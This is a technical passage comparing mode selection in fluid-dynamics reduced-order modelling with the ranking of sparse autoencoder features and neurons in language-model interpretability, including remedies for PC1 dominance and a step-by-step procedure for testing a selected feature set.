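| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 62.9% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 92.0% | 58.1% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. On Gemma 2 9B, where PC1 is least dominant, important features recurred more often than the rest, as one would hope.

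The last two columns reveal a separate problem with the usual measure of reconstruction. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction of the total is a weighted average,

U_total = w₁ U_PC1 + (1 − w₁) U_rest,

where U_PC1 and U_rest are the unexplained fractions along PC1 and outside it. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so U_PC1 is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w₁).

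On GPT-2, w₁ is 0.9685, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 32. An SAE that leaves 0.44% of all variance unexplained therefore leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For Qwen2.5 7B, the factor is about 890.

### Why TopK leaves PC1 undetermined

Suppose the activation is 10v, where v is the PC1 direction. One feature pointing along v can represent it with an activation of 10. Two tilted features can do so just as well. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v and use

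d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u, d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u,

each with activation 10/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly 10v.

| | One aligned feature | Two, tilted by 60° | Two, tilted by 80° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of each | 10 | 10 | 28.8 |
| Sum of activations | 10 | 20 | 57.6 |
| Squared error after removing one | 100 | 100 | 829 |
| Squared error after removing all | 100 | 100 | 100 |

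All three versions reconstruct the activation perfectly and use at most two of the 64 places, so they have the same TopK loss. The direction u is also arbitrary. If two runs use perpendicular u's and a tilt of 60 degrees, the cosines between their features are only 0.25 in absolute value. Real SAEs spread the task over many more features. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1.

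The table also shows why the ranks are high. Removing one of a pair of strongly tilted features breaks the cancellation and does far more damage than removing both. The nearly parallel DMD modes had huge amplitudes for a similar reason. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation of the ranks by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. On four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

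They call the partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. At most 2.6% of tiles recurred in another run. A feature that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred every time, but half of the ten dictionaries had no such feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features have little impact, which is compatible with these results. They removed random groups of features, in which a few dozen tiles would have little effect, while Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the ranking. Over all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. PC1 may also have been less dominant in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, which normalized its activations. Its TopK SAEs explained only 89% of the variance on GPT-2, whereas PC1 alone would have explained 97% of the variance in Delisle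 and Tan's data.

### Remedies

The first remedy is to add a penalty β‖z‖₁ on the size of the activations. In the example, the aligned feature has the smallest sum of activations, so the penalty breaks the tie in its favor. On GPT-2, β = 0.3 raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than 1% change in sparsity or in reconstruction outside PC1.

However, the penalty raised the number of partly aligned features from about 65 to 1,307 per SAE, rather than simply replacing the tiles with one aligned feature. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50. They had become reproducible, but a ranking would still mostly list features that help to rebuild PC1. The right β also depends on the training setup. In a second experiment on GPT-2 with somewhat different settings, the same β left almost no feature active.

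The second remedy, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, removes PC1 before the SAE sees the data:

1. Subtract the average activation and compute v, the unit vector along PC1.
2. Replace each centered activation x with x − ⟨v, x⟩v, and train the SAE on the result.
3. When inserting the SAE into the model, add ⟨v, x⟩v and the average back to its output.

Fluid dynamicists do something similar when they subtract the average flow before computing POD. The bypass raised top-50 sharing to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the error outside PC1 by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%. Most other models improved by only a few percent. The bypass uses one extra coefficient per token, but on Qwen nearly all of the gain remained when the researchers compensated by reducing the SAE to 63 active features.

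Anyone with an existing dictionary can keep it and change only the ranking. They can exclude every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, which removed at most 4% of live features, or they can ignore the first token when measuring importance.

| Change, tested on GPT-2 | New training needed | Top 50 shared before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations (β = 0.3) | Yes | 6.4% | 94.9% |
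| PC1 bypass | Yes | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Exclude PC1-aligned features from the ranking | No | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Exclude the first token from the ranking | No | 5.5% | 70.0% |

Ignoring the first token won't work everywhere. On Qwen2.5 7B, PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance without it.

The kind of ablation matters too. The researchers replaced a feature's positive activations with other positive values from the same feature, instead of zeroing the feature. On GPT-2, 83% of the resulting top 50 features recurred without any other remedy, but on Pythia 1.4B only 27.5% did.

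The corrected rankings also gave more useful features on three of four models in a small behavioral test. The task was to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. Editing features from the original rankings never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. Excluding PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate was about 65% with or without the correction.

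Whitening, the first step of LIB, is a more radical change of inner product. It would make POD useless, because every direction would have the same variance and any rotation of the modes would be equally good. An SAE can still use sparsity to find directions. On Qwen2.5 7B, whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than the 38% from the bypass in the same test, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 finding by Saraswatula and Klindt that whitening helps SAE features classify text but makes reconstruction worse.

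Some published dictionaries need no correction. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each activation vector before encoding it. The fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 is 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction in the original coordinates, but 1.03 times in the normalized coordinates the SAE was trained on. An explained-variance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coordinates it was computed in.

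None of these changes makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With the bypass, the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

### Ranking neurons instead

A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, so everyone who ranks them starts from the same list and has no seed or dictionary size to choose. This advantage would matter little if neurons were uninterpretable, as most researchers believed until recently.

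A neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3 32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An apparently arbitrary mixture is often a meaning that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

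In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to that essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test, they kept only the most active neurons on each token, about 8% of those in the parts of the model that the token used, and the loss rose by just 2.9%.

That test used a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is readable, larger models have more of them to read for each token, which makes a good ranking more important.

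Shone and Dunlap answer two further objections to using neurons. They find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons from different depths can be compared. They also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. The need to change many neurons creates the same difficulty for a ranking by single ablations as feature splitting does.

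In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces circuits through neurons from start to finish.

Neurons seem like the better default for questions about feed-forward layers, because anyone with the model can check the list. But they don't cover what attention adds to the activations, while an SAE trained on the full activation vector can. Rankings of neurons also depend on some of the same choices as rankings of features. A ranking by size still has to account for the length of each neuron's output vector, and the neurons that produce massive activations would probably top any such ranking, though they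 would be the same neurons every time.

### What to report beside a ranking

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know which choices went into it and what happens when those choices change.

| Report | For flow modes | For SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of size | The weight of each variable and grid cell | Any normalization or whitening, and the coordinates used for the scores |
| Dominant component | Whether the average flow was subtracted | PC1's share of variance, and the error outside PC1 |
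| Amount and choice of data | The number of effectively independent snapshots | The text used, and whether it includes the first token |
| Reproducibility | Eigenvalue gaps beside their sampling errors | The share of top features that recur with another seed, beside the share for random features |
| Size of the model | The number of modes kept, and whether the cut splits a pair | The dictionary size, the sparsity rule, and results for at least one other size |
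| Groups | Scores for planes of near-equal modes | Scores for sets of features that overlap or cancel |

The seed comparison requires training a second SAE, which may take too much compute for a large model. Computing PC1 and each feature's cosine with it requires only a sample of activations, so there is little reason to omit this check.

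## Testing a selection by discarding the rest

A selection can pass the checks for mixing, spurious components and arbitrary choices and still leave out something essential to the system. To test for this, fluid dynamicists discard all but the chosen modes, run the reduced-order model, and compare its forecast with a simulation of the full flow. *Proper Orthogonal Decomposition Closure Models For Turbulent Flows* (Wang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2011) applies this test to a turbulent cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 1,000, comparing both the kinetic energy spectrum and the history of each coefficient. Both comparisons are useful because a model of a chaotic flow can keep a realistic spectrum long after its state has diverged from the simulation's.

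The test is harder to pass under conditions the data did not cover. Taira and colleagues explain that POD modes change shape with the flow conditions and geometry, so a model built for one condition may be of little use for another. The channel-flow models that became unstable at a new Reynolds number are an example. Ahmed, Pawar and colleagues (2021), in *On closures for reduced order models*, compare this to the distinction between training and test data in machine learning, and note that reduced-order models have so far fulfilled their promise only for a small set of standard flows.

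### Projection error and model error

A failed forecast can have two causes. Let x be the true state, Px its orthogonal projection onto the kept modes, and x_r the state that the reduced-order model predicts. Then

x − x_r = (x − Px) + (Px − x_r).

The total error of a model that keeps only some modes has two parts. The projection error is what the kept modes cannot represent, and the model error arises because the kept modes evolve without the others. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths sum to the squared length of the total error. A model normally starts from the projection of the true state, so its model error is initially zero. *Neural Closure Models for Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that the model then quickly drifts from the projected solution.

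A small projection error doesn't guarantee a small model error. Take a system with one large coefficient a and one small coefficient b:

da/dt = a(1 − 100b), db/dt = 0.5a² − 50b.

The system has a steady state at a = 1 and b = 0.01, where b holds 0.01% of the energy. Discarding b therefore causes a projection error of only 1%. But the equation for a then becomes da/dt = a, so a grows by a factor of 148 in five time units. In the full system, b limits the growth of a, much as the shift mode limits the oscillation in the cylinder wake.

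One can repair the model without restoring b. In general, the kept coefficients obey da/dt = f(a, b), while a Galerkin model uses f(a, 0). A closure term c(a) estimates the difference from the kept coefficients alone:

c(a) ≈ f(a, b) − f(a, 0).

In the example, b soon settles close to 0.01a², so c(a) = −a³. The corrected model, da/dt = a − a³, again has a steady state at a = 1.

### Closure terms

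The traditional closure is extra viscosity, because the discarded modes mostly drain energy from the kept ones. The first POD model of a turbulent boundary layer used this closure, and Wang and colleagues write that a model of a turbulent flow "simply fails" without some closure. But adding a constant viscosity in effect simulates a flow with a lower Reynolds number, and *Minimal subspace rotation on the Stiefel manifold for stabilization and enhancement* (2015) objects that the corrected equations are no longer a projection of the true ones.

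Keeping every important mode is rarely practical, because the computation in a Galerkin model grows with the cube of the number of modes. The 2021 review by Ahmed and colleagues lists a wind farm that needs 430 POD modes to capture 80% of the energy and an atmospheric flow that needs 2,000.

Recent closures are learned from data. *Hybrid ROM-PINN Framework for Closure Modeling in Convection-Dominated Systems* (Kaya, Koc and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to reproduce the exact difference f(a, b) − f(a, 0), computed from full solutions. One test used the two-dimensional Burgers equations, a simplified model of fluid motion, with training data covering Reynolds numbers from 1,000 to 6,000. Three modes held 87% of the energy. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the size of the velocity field.

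| Reynolds number | 3 modes | 3 modes with closure | Projection onto 3 modes | 25 modes | 50 modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 | 2.71 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3,500 | 3.78 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 5,500 | 4.12 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.68 | 2.41 |
| 8,000 | 4.32 | 2.40 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 3.60 |

At Reynolds numbers of 1,500 and above, the closure removed nearly all the model error. At the final time and a Reynolds number of 8,000, the total error was 7.58% without the closure and 3.22% with it, and the projection error was 3.18%. Since the squares of the projection and model errors sum to the square of the total error, the model error fell from about 6.9% to 0.5%. At a Reynolds number of 500, also outside the training range, the closure helped much less on average.

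The last two columns show that adding modes can make a forecast worse. Going from 25 modes to 50 can't raise the projection error, so the increase in forecast error at the three highest Reynolds numbers must come from the model error. Kaya and colleagues saw something similar in a cylinder wake, where four modes with a closure followed the true coefficients better than 34 modes without one. But their network also receives the time as an input, so its success doesn't prove that the kept coefficients alone determine the effect of the discarded ones.

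In *Physics Guided Machine Learning for Variational Multiscale Reduced Order Modeling*, Ahmed, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) trained closures for two merging vortices at Reynolds numbers up to 1,000 and tested them up to 3,000. With six modes, the closures lowered the mean squared error of the coefficients at least tenfold. Without a closure, the errors were largest in the last few of the six modes. Modes interact most with their neighbors in the energy order, and the cutoff had removed the neighbors that came after these last modes. The components just above a cutoff may therefore look less useful than they are.

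Their best closure produced a flow that nearly matched the best possible six-mode reconstruction but still differed clearly from the true flow. They reduced this projection error with a second network that represents the next 14 modes using two variables. The whole model ran in 64 seconds, compared with 604 seconds for a 20-mode Galerkin model and 1,860 seconds for the full simulation.

Two papers extend closures. *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) learns a probability distribution for the correction, so each forecast includes a measure of its uncertainty. *Self-Adaptive Model-Order Reduction for Shock-Dominated Problems* (2026) predicts the discarded part of the state from the kept coordinates and uses that prediction in the reduced model.

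A good closure can hide a poor selection of modes, because a test that includes a closure measures the two together. A fair comparison of two rankings either leaves out the closure or fits the same kind of closure to both.

### Choosing modes that predict the others

If a network will reconstruct the discarded modes, the best modes to keep may not be the most energetic. Koike, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse POD Mode Selection and Manifold Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks*, choose the modes and train the network together. Their method starts with the 100 leading POD modes and gives the coefficient zⱼ of each mode a weight ωⱼ. The reconstruction is

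x̂ = Σⱼ ωⱼzⱼφⱼ + W h(ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …),

where h is a neural network and W is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular to the kept modes. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ(|ω₁| + |ω₂| + …). The researchers raise λ gradually, which drives more and more weights to zero, until 15 modes remain. A further constraint prevents the network from using a mode whose weight is zero. They then fix the 15 modes and retrain the decoder without the penalty.

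They tested the method on a bump moving at constant speed, on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and on a slice of turbulent channel flow with 12,288 grid points. They also trained the same decoder on the 15 most energetic modes to separate the effect of the selection from that of the network.

| Data | Relative error, 15 leading modes | Relative error, 15 selected modes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bump | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
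| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Channel, velocity along the flow | 0.00077 | 0.00066 |
| Channel, velocity perpendicular to the walls | about 0.013 | 0.0087 |

In the channel, the method's error was 51% lower than the best earlier method's for the velocity along the flow and 78% lower for the velocity perpendicular to the walls. The earlier method chooses modes one at a time and uses a cubic polynomial as its decoder. Most of the gain came from the network. For the velocity along the flow, the network with the leading modes already had about 45% less error than the earlier method, and selecting modes lowered the network's error by only another 14%. For the perpendicular velocity, selecting modes lowered the network's error by 33%. The modes kept for that velocity were mode 1 and then mostly modes between 43 and 60, which Koike and colleagues connect with the small, brief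 motions that carry momentum toward and away from the wall.

These results don't contradict the theorem about POD, which covers only linear reconstruction. For the moving bump, the method kept mostly odd-numbered modes among those with the highest energy. It probably kept one mode from each traveling pair and let the network infer the other, but a Galerkin model needs both.

The errors are reconstruction errors over all the training snapshots. For the channel, the decoder fits several hundred functions to 1,000 snapshots, so some of its accuracy may not carry over to other snapshots. Koike and colleagues list joint training with a reduced-order model as future work. The study shows which modes best predict the others at the same instant. Finding out which modes govern the flow would require running the selected modes forward in time.

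### Splicing a reconstruction into a language model

The simplest such test for an SAE is to replace an activation x with its reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the prediction loss rises. Delisle and Tan call this rise the splice cost. It can be large even when the reconstruction error is small. For example, the robot policy never succeeded with an SAE spliced in, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance.

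A splice at one layer differs from a reduced-order model because the later layers are complete and can use everything in the spliced activation. It is like projecting a flow's state onto a few modes once and then continuing with the full simulation. This measures the effect of projection error but involves no model error, because the full simulation still includes the dynamics of the discarded modes. Splicing at every layer is closer to a reduced-order model, since errors from one layer then reach the next SAE. A small increase in loss from a splice at one layer is no evidence that a chain of SAEs would work.

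SAEs compress activations better than principal components at the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, which use 64 active features per token, did better than both the 64 leading principal components and 64 components chosen separately for each token. The SAEs still left a sizable share of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary either. *SAEBench* also tests concept detection, the separation of concepts and automated interpretability. According to Delisle and Tan, its results show that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve these measures. They also cite 2026 work by Chanin, who found that several benchmark scores were noisy and that scores sometimes did not reflect the recovery of known features. Flaws in the measures may therefore explain some of the disagreement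 between them.

### Keeping only the selected features

To test a selection S, one keeps its features, removes all the others, and measures how much of the behavior survives. Let m be a measure of the behavior, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. The usual score, often called faithfulness, is

(m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(all) − m(∅)),

where m(∅) is the result with every feature removed or set to its average. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 normally, 0.2 with no features and 2.44 with the 50 selected ones. The score is 2.24/2.8, or 80%.

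The reverse test removes the 50 features and keeps the rest. If the logit difference is still 2.0, 64% of the behavior remains without the selected features. The 50 features are nearly sufficient for the behavior, but the model has other ways to produce it. Suppressing the behavior would require removing a larger set.

Samuel Marks and colleagues popularized this approach with sparse feature circuits, which are small networks of SAE features that together produce a behavior. According to Guo and colleagues, Marks's 2025 paper uses attribution to find the features and then intervenes on them. Guo and colleagues also compared attribution with correlation, rank tests and a probe's slope on held-out prompts. Attribution still did better after they divided each effect by the size of the edit, so its advantage did not come merely from choosing features with large activations.

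### The SAE's error term

Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + e. The error is the closest counterpart of the discarded modes, and a keep-only test has to specify what happens to it. Guo and colleagues keep it unchanged in their interventions, which is sensible for measuring the effect of one feature. In a keep-only test, this resembles giving a reduced-order model the true values of the discarded coefficients at every step. The error may contribute to the behavior, and its contribution would then be wrongly attributed to the selected features. One should therefore run the test both with and without e.

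Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper, cited by Delisle and Tan, that a linear function of the activation x predicts much of the error e. A trained SAE computes x̂ from x, so x determines e completely, and the surprising part is how much of the relationship is linear. The predictor of Engels and colleagues uses all of x, whereas a closure may use only the kept coefficients. The SAE counterpart of a closure would predict e from the feature activations alone. If that worked, one could add the prediction to the reconstruction without storing anything else.

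### Features that matter only together

Ablating one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a substitute. Suppose two features both have activation 1 and the output is y = min(1, z₁ + z₂). Removing either one leaves y at 1, so each has an ablation effect of zero, but removing both lowers y to 0. Attribution also gives each feature a score of zero, because the slope is zero when z₁ + z₂ is above 1. A ranking by either score would discard both features, and the behavior would then disappear in a keep-only test.

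Other combinations fail differently:

| Output, with both activations at 1 | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, z₁ + z₂): either is enough | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| z₁z₂: both are necessary | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| z₁ + z₂: independent contributions | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The single effects sum to the correct joint effect only in the last row. They sum to 0 instead of −1 in the first row, and to −2 instead of −1 in the second. Features that cancel, like those that rebuild PC1, must also be tested together.

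Testing every pair among 20,000 features would take about 200 million ablations per prompt. A shortcut, based on the last column, is to remove a large group of candidates and restore them one at a time. This takes only one run per candidate and finds features that have substitutes. But removing many features at once may push the model into states it never normally reaches, so this test should only supplement ordinary ablation.

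### A procedure for 20,000 features and time to read 50

The numbers below are starting points to adjust to the available time and compute.

1. State the use. Write down the behavior, the output that measures it, the kind of edit and its strength. Divide the prompts into a set for ranking, a set for checking and a set to leave untouched until the end. Include some text of a different kind in the last set.

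2. Splice in the whole dictionary. If the behavior disappears, no selection of features can be trusted to explain it, and a different SAE or a ranking of neurons is the better choice.

3. Compute two rankings on the same prompts, one by energy and one by average absolute attribution. A forward and a backward pass per prompt supply both. Then ablate the top 200 features of each ranking singly and use the measured effects to reorder them.

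4. Inspect where the rankings disagree, using this table as a guide.

| Energy | Effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A central feature, a large edit, or a feature that helps to rebuild PC1 |
| Low | High | A sensitive direction that an energy ranking would miss |
| High | Low | A substitute exists, the feature serves another output, or the model ignores it |

A reader can examine perhaps 30 features with large effects, 10 with high energy but little effect, and 10 chosen at random, mixed so that the reader doesn't know which group a feature comes from. If the random features seem just as relevant, the reader's explanations are weak evidence.

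5. Run the checks. Look for examples of the concept on which the feature stays silent, compare each ablation with a random edit of equal size, and measure the feature's alignment with PC1. Train a second SAE with another seed if compute allows. Score features that overlap, cancel or replace one another as a group, and restore removed candidates one at a time to find substitutes.

6. Fix the final set and write down its predicted effect. Then test it on the untouched prompts at the intended strength. Keep only the set, then remove only the set, each time with and without the SAE's error term. Run the same tests on the 50 features with the most energy and on random sets with similar energy.

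How the selection fails in the last step indicates what to change. If it works only when the error term is present, the dictionary is missing part of the behavior. If the whole dictionary works but the 50 features don't, the set is too small or lacks features that act together, and repeating the test with 100 and 200 features will show how much of the behavior returns as the set grows. If the selection works on the ranking prompts but not on new ones, it is probably overfitted to those prompts, and the remedy is to rank again on more varied text and test on another fresh set.
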